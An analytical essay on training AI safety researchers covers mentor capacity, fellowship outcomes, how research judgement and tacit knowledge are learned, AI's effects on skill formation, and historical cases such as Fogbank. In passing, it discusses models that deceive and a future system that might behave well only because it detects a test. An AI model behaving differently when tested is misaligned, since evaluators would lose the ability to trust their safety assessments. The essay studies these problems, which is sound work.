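A mentor could realistically train three researchers a year. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort and now runs three cohorts a year, so a mentor who took part every time would train between three and four. Many mentors won't take part every time. Filan's *MATS mentor selection* describes a programme in which the median fellow shared a mentor with one other person. Nobody has measured the share of trainees who become mentors. According to MATS, about 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, so a figure of one in ten for mentors isn't absurd, but founding a company is different from mentoring researchers.

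Giving each mentor more trainees won't necessarily help. If a mentor takes six trainees instead of three, and each gets so much less attention that only one in twenty becomes a mentor, the pool of mentors grows by the same 24%, but the mentor has spent more time. Raising the share of trainees who become mentors would be better, for example by keeping the most promising fellows for a second period instead of taking new ones.

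The two-year delay also limits what training can achieve before an early deadline. Someone who finishes training in December 2027 will start mentoring in December 2029. On Cotra's forecast of roughly 2031, that leaves time to train perhaps one more generation. If dangerous AI arrives within a year, today's trainees won't mentor anyone before then. A team that triples every year grows much faster than 24% a year, so it must take supervisors from elsewhere or assign more people to each one.

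### How long it takes to become useful

Bergal, of Coefficient Giving, has seen people go from getting involved to doing useful work in less than a year "in many cases", even among university students. Bergal therefore thinks training still looks good if AI develops very quickly, except for programmes aimed at high-school pupils. Bergal has seen many trainees, but this impression is about those who succeeded, and many others may have taken longer.

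Most people also start that year late in their education. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the median MATS fellow is 27, that about 15% already have a doctorate, and that people with earlier research experience do much better on average. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, was given a book about superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science, took a master's degree in machine learning and started a doctorate, all partly as preparation. He began safety research in 2022, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. He took about a year to get there from his first safety research, but eight years from receiving the book.

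A year is a reasonable estimate for training a capable programmer or scientist to do useful alignment research under guidance, but it is probably too short to train an overseer. If a newcomer in the illustrative model needed three years to be ready to oversee AI, only 12 months of the 36-month window would be left, and the value of the training would fall from 18.0 months to 3.6. Funders who expect a window should therefore prefer people with research experience, who may need months rather than years of training.

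### What outsiders could do at crunch time

Training is of limited use to people who don't have access to the most important models. AI companies separate safety research, where ideas are tested, from implementation, where they are built into products. Implementation is difficult because a change that makes a model less harmful may also make it worse at coding or following instructions. MATS found that nobody can learn implementation outside the companies, which mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers because they already know the systems.

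This weakens premise 1, that only trained people could do the work if there is no automation window. If safety work became urgent, a company could move hundreds of engineers onto it within days. They would know little about alignment, but a few experienced researchers could tell them what to build. An outsider who knows the alignment literature but has never seen the company's code might take longer to become useful. But the engineers can't replace people who know which tests to trust, so there is a stronger case for training people in research judgement than in technical skill.

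Much of the research doesn't require the strongest models. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that outsiders do excellent interpretability work (studying what happens inside a model) on open models, which are about as capable as the best models were a year or so earlier. Work on supervising AI that is stronger than its supervisor depends more on new models, because some problems appear only when the gap in ability is large enough. Results on weaker models may also fail to carry over to stronger ones, as happened with one of Wen and colleagues' methods.

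Outsiders without access to the strongest models could still advise governments, build tools on open models for insiders to try, or review the evidence that a company publishes. But reviewers would need the logs as well as the write-ups, so companies would have to share more than they usually do. Some people in the field think that safety workers do most of their good by helping others understand the risk, which needs no access. Yet according to *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised*, nearly all entry programmes aim at researchers, despite broad agreement that research isn't the most neglected career.

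Companies could also let outsiders in before they are needed. Fellows at Anthropic get close mentorship from its researchers and about $15,000 a month for computing. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a new Anthropic Residency, a paid placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. People who have done either programme know the staff and some of the tools, so a company could bring them back quickly. That familiarity may be more valuable at crunch time than anything they learned about alignment, and keeping a list of these people would cost little.

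### What brought people into the field

In 2023, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, surveyed a few hundred people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. Of those who replied, 60% named a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding. A quarter named university groups, 20% named the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and 12% named effective altruism conferences.

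The 60% figure is impressive because people could have written "my partner" or "curiosity", and some did. But the survey started from people who had already entered the field or were close to it, so it doesn't measure how many others attended the same groups and conferences and then did something else. Suppose that 200 people name a programme. The survey would give the same 60% whether 2,000 or 20,000 people had attended it, but the programme may have helped one in ten attendees in the first case and one in a hundred in the second.

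Naming an influence also doesn't mean that the person would have stayed out of the field without it. Julian Hazell, who worked on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, counts a career grant and a fellowship among the important influences on his path. He also says that he would probably have entered the field anyway, and that the programmes made him useful much faster. Arriving a year early is a modest gain over a long career, but if dangerous AI is three years away, that year could be a third of all the work the person will ever do on the problem.

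Without programmes like MATS, Kidd says, junior researchers apply for funding, move to a city with safety organisations and hope that a mentor answers their emails. Some of them would succeed. Somebody could measure how much a programme adds by comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. MATS is unusually well placed to do this because it keeps a waiting list, which had about 63 people in summer 2026. Since applications predict performance poorly, the last applicants admitted and the first ones left out are probably quite similar.

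Alumni also credit programmes with benefits other than teaching. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 people said the programme had increased their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, 24 that it had given them professional connections, and 21 that they had got a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV helps someone get a job ahead of another candidate, but it doesn't add much to the total amount of good research. The connections may add more, because they help people who need each other to meet.

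### Where trainees go afterwards

About 80% of people who finish the better-known fellowships seem to stay in AI safety. Richards reports that in early to mid 2024, 78% of the MATS alumni who answered a survey were doing alignment work, including 29% who were doing it independently. Clay collected 647 profiles of fellows and alumni from nine programmes for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and also got about 80%. MATS has more recently given roughly the same figure for its alumni.

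These figures agree, but they may share a bias. Only 72 of about 157 alumni (46%) answered the 2024 survey, so the true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other 85 did, to 90%, if all of them did. It is probably in the upper half of that range, since people who have left a field are less likely to answer its surveys, but some of those who didn't answer were surely just busy. MATS acknowledges this problem in its 2025 survey, which was voluntary and attracted mostly successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound.

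Clay's method doesn't depend on people answering, but it has a similar weakness. He used LinkedIn, where people who are proud of a fellowship are more likely to list it, and he judged by eye who was working in AI safety. In his data, 11% of the fellows did another fellowship afterwards. That is a sensible second stage of training for some, but others may not have found a job, and counting them as still in the field makes the placement record look better than it is.

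The 80% figure for MATS also cannot apply to fellowships in general unless the field is growing much faster than anyone has measured. If 2,000 people finish fellowships in 2026 and 80% stay, the field would gain 1,600 people in a year, more than twice the 620 technical staff counted in 2025. Less selective programmes probably place a much smaller share of their graduates than MATS does.

### Trainees who go on to build more capable AI

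Some graduates take jobs making AI more capable, a loss that the illustrative model left out. In the 2024 survey, one respondent (1.4%) had done so. MATS also listed two alumni in such jobs who answered after the data had closed, at least one of them at Anthropic. Including both would raise the share to about 4%. This weakly suggests that people who answer late, or never, are more likely to have gone into such work.

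Other records show a larger share of people in capability work than the 2024 survey does. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the people in his data, around 30, worked at frontier AI companies outside the teams explicitly responsible for safety, though some of them may have policy or security jobs that don't speed up AI at all. The ratio of safety workers to capability workers is about 56 to 1 in the 2024 survey, 18 to 1 in Clay's data and 8 to 1 in MATS's longer-running career data on its alumni.

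Training does more good than harm as long as the capability workers it produces do less damage than the safety workers it produces do good. There is some reason to expect this. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a programme that adds 500 to each expands capability work by 5% and safety work by 50%. Such a programme might still be harmful if the extra capability work brings danger forward by more than the extra safety work can make up for. But the actual split is far more favourable to safety than half and half, and some of the people who joined AI companies would have done so without the fellowship.

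The averages could still hide a few very harmful cases. People worried about AI risk helped found Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and some critics think this alone means that past efforts to build the field did more harm than good. Bergal replies that the same efforts produced the wider movement to prevent AI catastrophes, and that without them the world would probably face the danger less prepared and not much later. Bergal also expects future trainees to speed up AI development much less, because AI now attracts enormous amounts of money and talent anyway. That seems right for the typical trainee, who would join a company with thousands of employees, but it is less reassuring about programmes that teach people to start companies.

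Job titles also don't show all the effects of a researcher's work. Training models on human feedback began as safety work, and it made chatbots useful enough to attract the investment that followed. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that all safety work is capability work to some extent, and was 50-50 on whether developing that technique had sped up AI unnecessarily. A graduate who does similar work today would count as a success in all of these surveys.

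## How research judgement is learned, and what AI assistance does to learning

A newcomer can often do useful research within a year, but overseeing AI also takes judgement, and nobody has measured how long people need to acquire it. Premise 3, that nobody can produce the skill on demand, depends on how people spend their training. An AI that explains papers well could cut the time to weeks if trainees mostly read, but it will help much less if they mostly make research decisions and find out months later whether those were good.

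### What written instructions leave out

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. For example, you can recognise a friend's face but couldn't write instructions that would let a stranger pick it out of a crowd. The sociologist Harry Collins found a way to study this kind of knowledge in laboratories.

In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser. Anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although a lot had been published by then. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, phone calls and staff who moved between them, and attempts often failed even after a visit.

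In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that people building a laser from a circuit diagram were missing details such as the length of a wire. They naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had visited another laboratory built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

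The experts didn't fully understand their lasers either. One laboratory gave others the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, and a group that tried to machine them that way couldn't do it. An American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail and succeeded completely. So newcomers can pick up an expert's mistaken beliefs along with the skill, and may need to experiment to tell them apart.

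Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge to include both what scientists cannot write down and what they simply haven't written down. AI could learn much of the second kind from records of research sessions and pass it on. But a newcomer may not know what to ask. Some of the laser scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which kept important details from visitors who didn't know they mattered. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes Russian measurements that took about twenty years to repeat in the West, partly because nobody had passed on the tacit knowledge.

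In alignment research, the equivalent of the short lead might be the habit of reading the transcripts behind a surprising score. That rule is easy to write down, but it is harder to explain which scores are surprising enough to deserve a day of reading. Laser builders also had the advantage of seeing at once when a laser didn't work. A researcher who sets up a deception test badly may find no sign of deception, which is also what a good test of an honest model would find.

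### How researchers say they learned taste

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguishes research taste from technique, which includes skills like programming and training models. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he calls taste "probably the hardest one to develop". His *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) explains that this is because testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year.

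Olah suggests listing research ideas, asking a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discussing the disagreements. If the mentor can rate 20 ideas in an hour, the newcomer gets feedback on as many ideas as they could test in almost seven years at three a year. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, compares the process to training a neural network on very little data, with the mentor supplying the labels. He advises newcomers to predict the mentor's answer before asking, and to find out what they missed when the prediction is wrong.

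This is a good reason to think mentoring speeds up learning, but the ratings are opinions. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who also works on AI safety, spent years mastering Bayesian machine learning and then understood why it would never work. In *Two rules for good research taste*, he recalls feeling that the experienced people around him must have known and hadn't told him. Christian Szegedy, a researcher who responded to Olah's exercises, said most of his errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since we hear less from people who ignored their mentors and failed.

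Newcomers therefore quickly learn to agree with their mentors. Whether they also learn to judge research correctly depends on how the mentors acquired their own judgement.

### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied experts whose intuition works. They expected to disagree about when to trust intuition but largely agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that people should trust an intuition only if the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has had a real opportunity to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that learning from experience requires immediate, accurate feedback.

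Some nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and identified the signs, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. A later team turned these signs into a course for new nurses. So tacit knowledge can sometimes be made teachable, if somebody finds people who have it and can check that they are right.

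Running alignment experiments meets the two conditions fairly well. A training run crashes or finishes, a repeat shows how much the score varies, and the researcher usually sees these results within hours or days. But experience doesn't correct every mistake. In 1969, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked expert statisticians, including two textbook authors, how large a sample they would use in various studies. Their intuitive answers broke rules they knew. A newcomer should therefore learn to calculate how many repeats an experiment needs instead of waiting to develop a feel for it.

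Choosing research directions is much harder to learn. Results take months or years, and they depend partly on luck and on what other people do. The models also change, so a lesson from one generation may not apply to the next. Suppose a researcher picks the better of two directions 62% of the time. That rate would explain how often safety researchers initially agreed on TASTE. Showing reliably that the researcher wasn't guessing would take about 130 choices with known results, or more than 40 years at three results a year.

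Published work doesn't give a quick answer either. *TastyBench* tested whether models could predict which papers would gather citations fastest, and the models did badly. But nobody gave people the same task, so we don't know whether experienced researchers would do any better. *TastyBench* also leaves open how far skill at designing experiments carries over to choosing problems. Training programmes rely on some carry-over when they start newcomers on small, quick projects.

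Judging whether a future system is safe meets neither condition. The system may behave unlike anything the assessor has seen, or may behave well only because it detects a test. The assessor also gets almost no feedback. If a company deploys a model and no catastrophe follows, the assessment may have been sound, or the model may have been too weak to cause one.

AI depends on feedback too, and has progressed most where feedback is quick and reliable. So the skills a newcomer can learn quickly are mostly the ones AI is taking over, while the skills overseers will still need are slow to learn and hard to test. This supports premise 3, but also raises doubts about whether a training programme can teach those skills at all.

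### Whether seniority makes safety judgements better

As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. After watching and interviewing them, he felt that he knew each one and could predict how well they would do. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. It is a good reason to discount an assessor's confidence, especially if the assessor, unlike Kahneman, never learns how the candidates did.

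A senior safety assessor gets nothing comparable. Suppose one assessor approves every model and another would reject a dangerous one, but all ten models they have seen were safe. Both then have ten correct approvals and ten years of experience, and a company has no way to tell which of them to keep.

Seniority is a particularly weak sign of research judgement in a field this young. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his early success was mostly luck, and that people in a tiny, fast-growing field can extremely quickly become some of its most experienced researchers. He has also observed that researchers generally become confident in their intuitions long before those intuitions are correct.

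Researchers in Klein's tradition often identify experts by asking their colleagues. This works for fire officers because their colleagues largely agree on who is good and can see how far the fires spread. Safety researchers agree much less, as TASTE showed, and have no record of catastrophes prevented. On present evidence, we cannot tell how much skill is behind a senior researcher's judgement that a future system is safe.

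But a safety judgement has parts, and people can be experts in some of them. LitCharts' summary of Kahneman's later book, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, gives the example of psychotherapists, who see immediately how a patient reacts to a remark but wait years for ambiguous evidence about whether the treatment worked. Similarly, somebody who has run many tests for deception has often seen a test fail and found out why, so their opinion that a test would miss a certain kind of deception deserves more weight than their opinion that the system is safe.

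Programmes could add to this experience by training a hidden flaw into a model, giving a trainee a week to assess it, and then revealing the flaw. A trainee could assess perhaps 40 such models in a year, including some with no flaw, and would learn how often they miss something or raise a false alarm. The exercise would still leave out flaws that nobody has thought to plant.

Assessors could also be more consistent. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from their personality tests, then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's diagnoses. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was fitted to, because it weighed evidence the same way every time. A senior researcher could get some of this benefit by writing down, before seeing the results, how much each test will count. That would reduce random error but would not correct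 systematic mistakes.

### Faster output and retained skill

If judgement comes from practice, it matters what AI does to the practice. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates what a person produces with AI from what they learn, which is

$$\Delta K = K_1 - K_0$$

where *K*₀ and *K*₁ are what the person can do without AI before and after a period of using it. A fellow who finishes a paper in half the time has clearly produced more, but *ΔK* could be higher, lower or zero.

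Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who had to learn Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The group with AI scored 17% lower on the quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

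The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill most relevant to supervising AI. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. More than half the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and the AI group did worse at every level of experience. Experienced researchers who move into a new part of alignment may therefore have the same problem as newcomers.

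Scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the AI. Four programmers who left all the coding to it finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. But the sample was small, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or able.

A larger trial had the opposite overall result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher on a test taken without it, and were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. Both groups studied for the same total time, but the AI group spent less of it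 writing and more of it reading and searching.

The two trials are compatible if AI is better at conveying facts and concepts than at building the ability to find mistakes. The students answered multiple-choice questions about a topic that AI could explain, while the programmers had to diagnose faults. Another difference is that Shen and Tamkin told participants to work as fast as they could, which probably encouraged them to delegate to the AI. Neither trial tested research judgement or followed anyone for longer than about a week.

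Fan also reviews trials by Barcaui and by teams led by Bastani, Kumar and Liu:

| Trial | Learners | Help from AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani | About 1,000 school pupils learning mathematics, across all groups | Ordinary chatbot | 17% lower exam scores, after 48% better practice |
| Bastani | Pupils in the same trial | Hints instead of solutions | No detectable loss, after 127% better practice |
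| Kumar | 968 people practising empathic communication | AI assessed and guided their attempts | Improved by 0.98 standard deviations |
| Liu | 1,222 people across several trials | Help on request, including solutions | Worse by 0.42 standard deviations |
| Barcaui | 120 learners | Unrestricted chatbot | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |

Bastani's trial randomly assigned pupils to get either hints or the ordinary chatbot, so the different results aren't only a matter of better students asking better questions. The design of the tool can change what people learn. Tools built for learning may do better still. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), people who used a purpose-built learning environment gained 0.56 standard deviations more than users of a plain assistant, although the test measured only immediate gains. The environment's lead over an AI that acted as a teacher was smaller and could have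 been due to chance.

More struggle isn't always better, however. In another trial that Fan describes, 329 students got different kinds of AI feedback over a semester. Students who received only questions to reflect on often ignored them, and 12.1% revised their work, compared with 27.5% of those who also received direct advice. A newcomer who has been stuck on the same error for three days has probably stopped learning from it.

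### Doctors after the AI is switched off

People who already have a skill may also lose it when AI does the work that kept them in practice. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of these examinations in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain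 some of the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it.

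The experienced Norwegian doctors had an odds ratio of 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), where 1 means no change. The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls below that interval, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely to have occurred in Norway. But AI didn't help these Norwegian doctors find more growths even while it was on. They may have paid little attention to it, and people are unlikely to lose a skill to a tool they ignore. Alignment researchers who let Claude write almost all their code rely on AI far more heavily.

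The seven less experienced doctors are the better comparison for trainees. Their detection rate was 31.9% before they used AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was switched off. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the rate after AI was no better than the rate before it. Some of these doctors did very few examinations in the final phase, so a small lasting gain or loss remains possible. But months of seeing the right places marked on a screen didn't clearly teach them to find them unaided. A trainee who spends months approving an AI's experiment plans might similarly learn very little about planning experiments.

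### Shorter training and lost practice

The most direct consequence of good AI teaching for premise 3 is that people could train later. In the earlier case, dangerous AI arrives at month 36 and only the last six months of research matter. A newcomer who needs a year's training has to start by month 18. If AI cuts training to six months, they can start at month 24, which gives the programme six more months to see whether an automation window opens.

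Shorter training is also a better investment today. If there is no window, danger comes at month 36 and mentor time stays the same, shortening the training raises its value from 20.4 months to 26.4. If danger comes at month 12 instead, a loss of 3.6 months becomes a gain of 2.4. By shortening training, AI teaching would therefore make it less urgent but more worthwhile.

How much time AI saves depends on what it speeds up. Suppose a newcomer spends four months of the year on reading and tools, and eight on research with a mentor. If AI doubles the speed of only the reading and tools, training still takes ten months. AI might speed up the mentored research too. Agents can now run in days an experiment that used to take a newcomer weeks, so a newcomer could test about 26 ideas a year instead of three. Getting the 130 results needed to show modest skill at choosing ideas would then take five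 years instead of more than 40. To learn from these results, the newcomer would have to choose each idea and predict its result before the agent started. This would mostly develop judgement about questions that experiments can settle quickly, and AI can increasingly answer those questions by trying every option.

The opposite risk is that newcomers never get the practice. Fan cites economic models in which companies automate entry-level tasks and juniors lose the work that would have taught them tacit skills, and early evidence that companies adopting AI hire fewer juniors. In alignment, the equivalent tasks are debugging training runs and reading disappointing results. If agents do both, a newcomer in 2028 might produce more papers than one in 2023 but be worse at noticing when a paper is wrong. People who trained before AI did this work would then be harder to replace.

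That matters most in a long window. If 100 people can oversee AI research, 10% leave each year and nobody replaces them, 73 are left after three years and 35 after ten. A field could manage for three years with the people it has, if it starts with enough of them. It couldn't do so for ten, although it would have time to notice the problem and change how it trains people. The people trained earlier would also need to stay in practice, and the Polish results are enough reason to have them do some research without AI.

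A sensible compromise is to let trainees use AI to explain concepts and criticise their plans, but have them choose experiments and diagnose some failures on their own. Programmes shouldn't assume that trainees will comply. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the programmers who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, 25% still did.

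## Historical cases of expertise lost, rebuilt and redeployed

Premise 3 implies that a field that stops training people cannot quickly rebuild its expertise when needed or replace it with experts from a neighbouring field. Alignment research is too young to have lost and rebuilt expertise, so the evidence comes from older fields that lost experts, tried to recover old skills or quickly moved people to a new problem.

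### German universities after the dismissals and the bombing

From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from the universities. About ten years later, Allied bombs destroyed many of the universities' buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used these two events to compare how much research depends on people and on facilities. The two effects are normally hard to separate because a successful department attracts both good scientists and good laboratories. But the dismissals and the bombing had little to do with how well a department was likely to do later. Some science departments in Germany and Austria lost many of their staff while others lost nobody, and the bombing was similarly uneven.

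Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, four times the 0.05 reduction from losing 10% of its facilities. Losing a star scientist was especially harmful. The damage from bombing didn't last, but the departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, almost fifty years after the dismissals.

These departments kept their remaining staff and had decades to hire replacements, so their failure to recover is good evidence that money can't quickly replace a group of experts. One possible reason is that good researchers like to work near each other, so each loss makes the next appointment harder.

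For alignment, this supports keeping experienced people more than training new ones, because the universities lost established scientists rather than beginners. The evidence also concerns losses to single departments, not to a whole field. Many of the dismissed scientists carried on working abroad, so physics lost less than Göttingen did. Similarly, if a company's alignment team resigned and joined a rival, the company might take years to recover while the field lost very little.

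Buildings may matter more now, since research relies much more on expensive equipment than it did in the 1940s. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, point out that basic laboratory equipment is easy to replace because anyone can buy it, which fits Waldinger's result. A funder can also buy or rent graphics processors, though they are expensive, but nobody can buy access to a model that a company keeps private. An outside researcher who loses access to such a model may have no substitute.

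Ukraine is now losing both people and buildings to war. In *War and Science in Ukraine*, Ganguli and Waldinger found that Ukrainian scientists were publishing about 10% fewer papers, that about 5% of the most prolific ones had a foreign affiliation, and that 22% of the top universities had suffered physical destruction. If the German pattern holds, emigration will do longer-lasting damage than the loss of buildings, unless the scientists return.

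### Weapons designers without weapons tests

In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons by no longer designing them. Much of what designers know is tacit, so it would disappear if they retired without passing it on. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the Manhattan Project's physicists expected the hard part to be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new design laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Even outstanding scientists can be badly wrong about how much practical skill a new problem will require.

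The later history of nuclear weapons design is a closer parallel to alignment. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992, so its designers have since had to judge without exploding one whether ageing weapons would work. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* cites Linton Brooks, who ran the agency responsible for the weapons, on how few experienced designers were left by 2005. Those who had taken a weapon from concept to service and still worked at the laboratories would have fitted on one bus, and most of them could have retired the next day.

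The nuclear weapons laboratories trained successors. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, the laboratories gave them some of the world's most powerful supercomputers to simulate tests, and underground experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. Senior managers still think confidence in the weapons ultimately depends on expert judgement. It is hard to say whether the new generation's judgement is as good as the old one's, because nobody can check it against a full test.

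People who assess AI safety have much the same problem, with fewer resources. The new weapons designers could compare their simulations with decades of real tests and question colleagues who had run them. No alignment researcher has watched a superintelligent system succeed or fail, so newcomers have no one with that experience to learn from.

One experiment suggests that outsiders can rebuild some expertise without contact with experts. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how, in the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists with doctorates because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. The laboratory gave them only unclassified sources and asked for a credible design, which they produced in about two and a half years.

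But they already knew a bomb was possible, and they didn't have to build theirs. Experienced designers were also available to judge the result. By analogy, a few good physicists or programmers with no background in alignment could probably reconstruct much of the field from published papers. They would have more trouble telling which of their conclusions were right.

### Remaking Fogbank

Fogbank is a secret material inside some American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s and later had to relearn how to make it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the dates and costs in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009).

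In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a programme to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, and needed a new supply of a material called Fogbank. NNSA had kept few records of the manufacturing process, and almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. The agency had closed the factory in the 1990s and then dismantled all of it except a pilot plant that could make small amounts for testing.

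NNSA recognised the risk at the start and made a reasonable plan to build a new plant early enough to spend two years relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant during construction, and consider a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late. NNSA used the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, ran out of money for it when other weapons took priority, and paid for only some of the remaining work in 2004. It gave up on the substitute early, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

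In March 2007, NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The extra cost was $69 million, of which $22 million went to fixing production and $23 million to developing a substitute. The other $24 million kept the assembly plant on standby for a year, which included keeping its technicians in practice while they had nothing to assemble.

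The cause turned out to be the absence of an impurity that Fogbank needed. The old process had left a trace of it in the raw material, and modern cleaning removed it. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* cites an account of this in a Los Alamos journal, titled *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have told their successors about it. Keeping them on might still have helped, because they had used the old cleaning methods and might have noticed the difference.

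Sources disagree about how much of the trouble came from lost expertise. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denies having forgotten the recipe but concedes that the departure of experienced staff complicated the work. In a separate post, the Center argues that the audit shows terrible management, not a shortage of technical skill.

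The new plant opened around spring 2006, and NNSA was making good Fogbank by spring 2008. Relearning therefore took about two years, close to NNSA's estimate. The expertise had been lost, but most of the delay came from opening the plant late. An agency with seven years' warning could have absorbed two years of relearning, but a company that had to relearn alignment from scratch within Cotra's twelve months would fail even if it managed the work perfectly.

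Construction was slow partly because the Fogbank plant was the first new manufacturing facility at the site in 30 years, so nobody there had recent practice. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. Other projects probably have the same problem. In February 2026, GAO reported that NNSA's major projects under construction were a combined 30 years behind schedule, up from 9 years in its 2023 report. Waldinger's finding that facilities recover quickly may apply only to facilities that many people know how to build.

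The 2009 audit also covers NNSA's refurbishment of another weapon, the B61 bomb. The Air Force had appointed an officer to monitor the work, but Air Force officials told GAO that he didn't have the technical or managerial expertise for the job. NNSA departed substantially from the agreed tests, and the Air Force raised no concerns until most of the testing was over and full production was about to begin. NNSA then agreed to run more tests, but planned to finish them only after the refurbished bombs had returned to service. An AI company could similarly put someone in charge of every safety assessment and get very little protection if that person lacked the expertise to judge the work.

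### Moving engineers into alignment at crunch time

A company could reassign its machine-learning engineers to alignment when the danger becomes urgent, rather than train alignment researchers now. This would cost nothing until the reassignment, but it is unclear whether people work well so far from what they know.

On average, researchers who change subject do less influential work. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, used millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers' new work departed from their earlier work. The larger the move, the lower the impact. They found this penalty in nearly every field, and it has grown over the past five decades. It also appeared when scientists turned to COVID-19, the nearest recent equivalent to crunch time. Despite the urgency, those who had moved furthest from their earlier work still tended to have less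 impact.

Some of the penalty may reflect how journals and universities treat outsiders. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of the paper under its earlier title suggests that journals' changing preferences could explain part of the result, or that the rewards of changing subject arrive later. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found penalties even among people who had barely started, both in admission to doctoral programmes at one large American university and in graduation from them. An admissions committee's doubts about outsiders wouldn't affect an engineer reassigned by their employer. But the true penalty at graduation could be larger than measured, because people admitted despite changing subject were probably unusually able.

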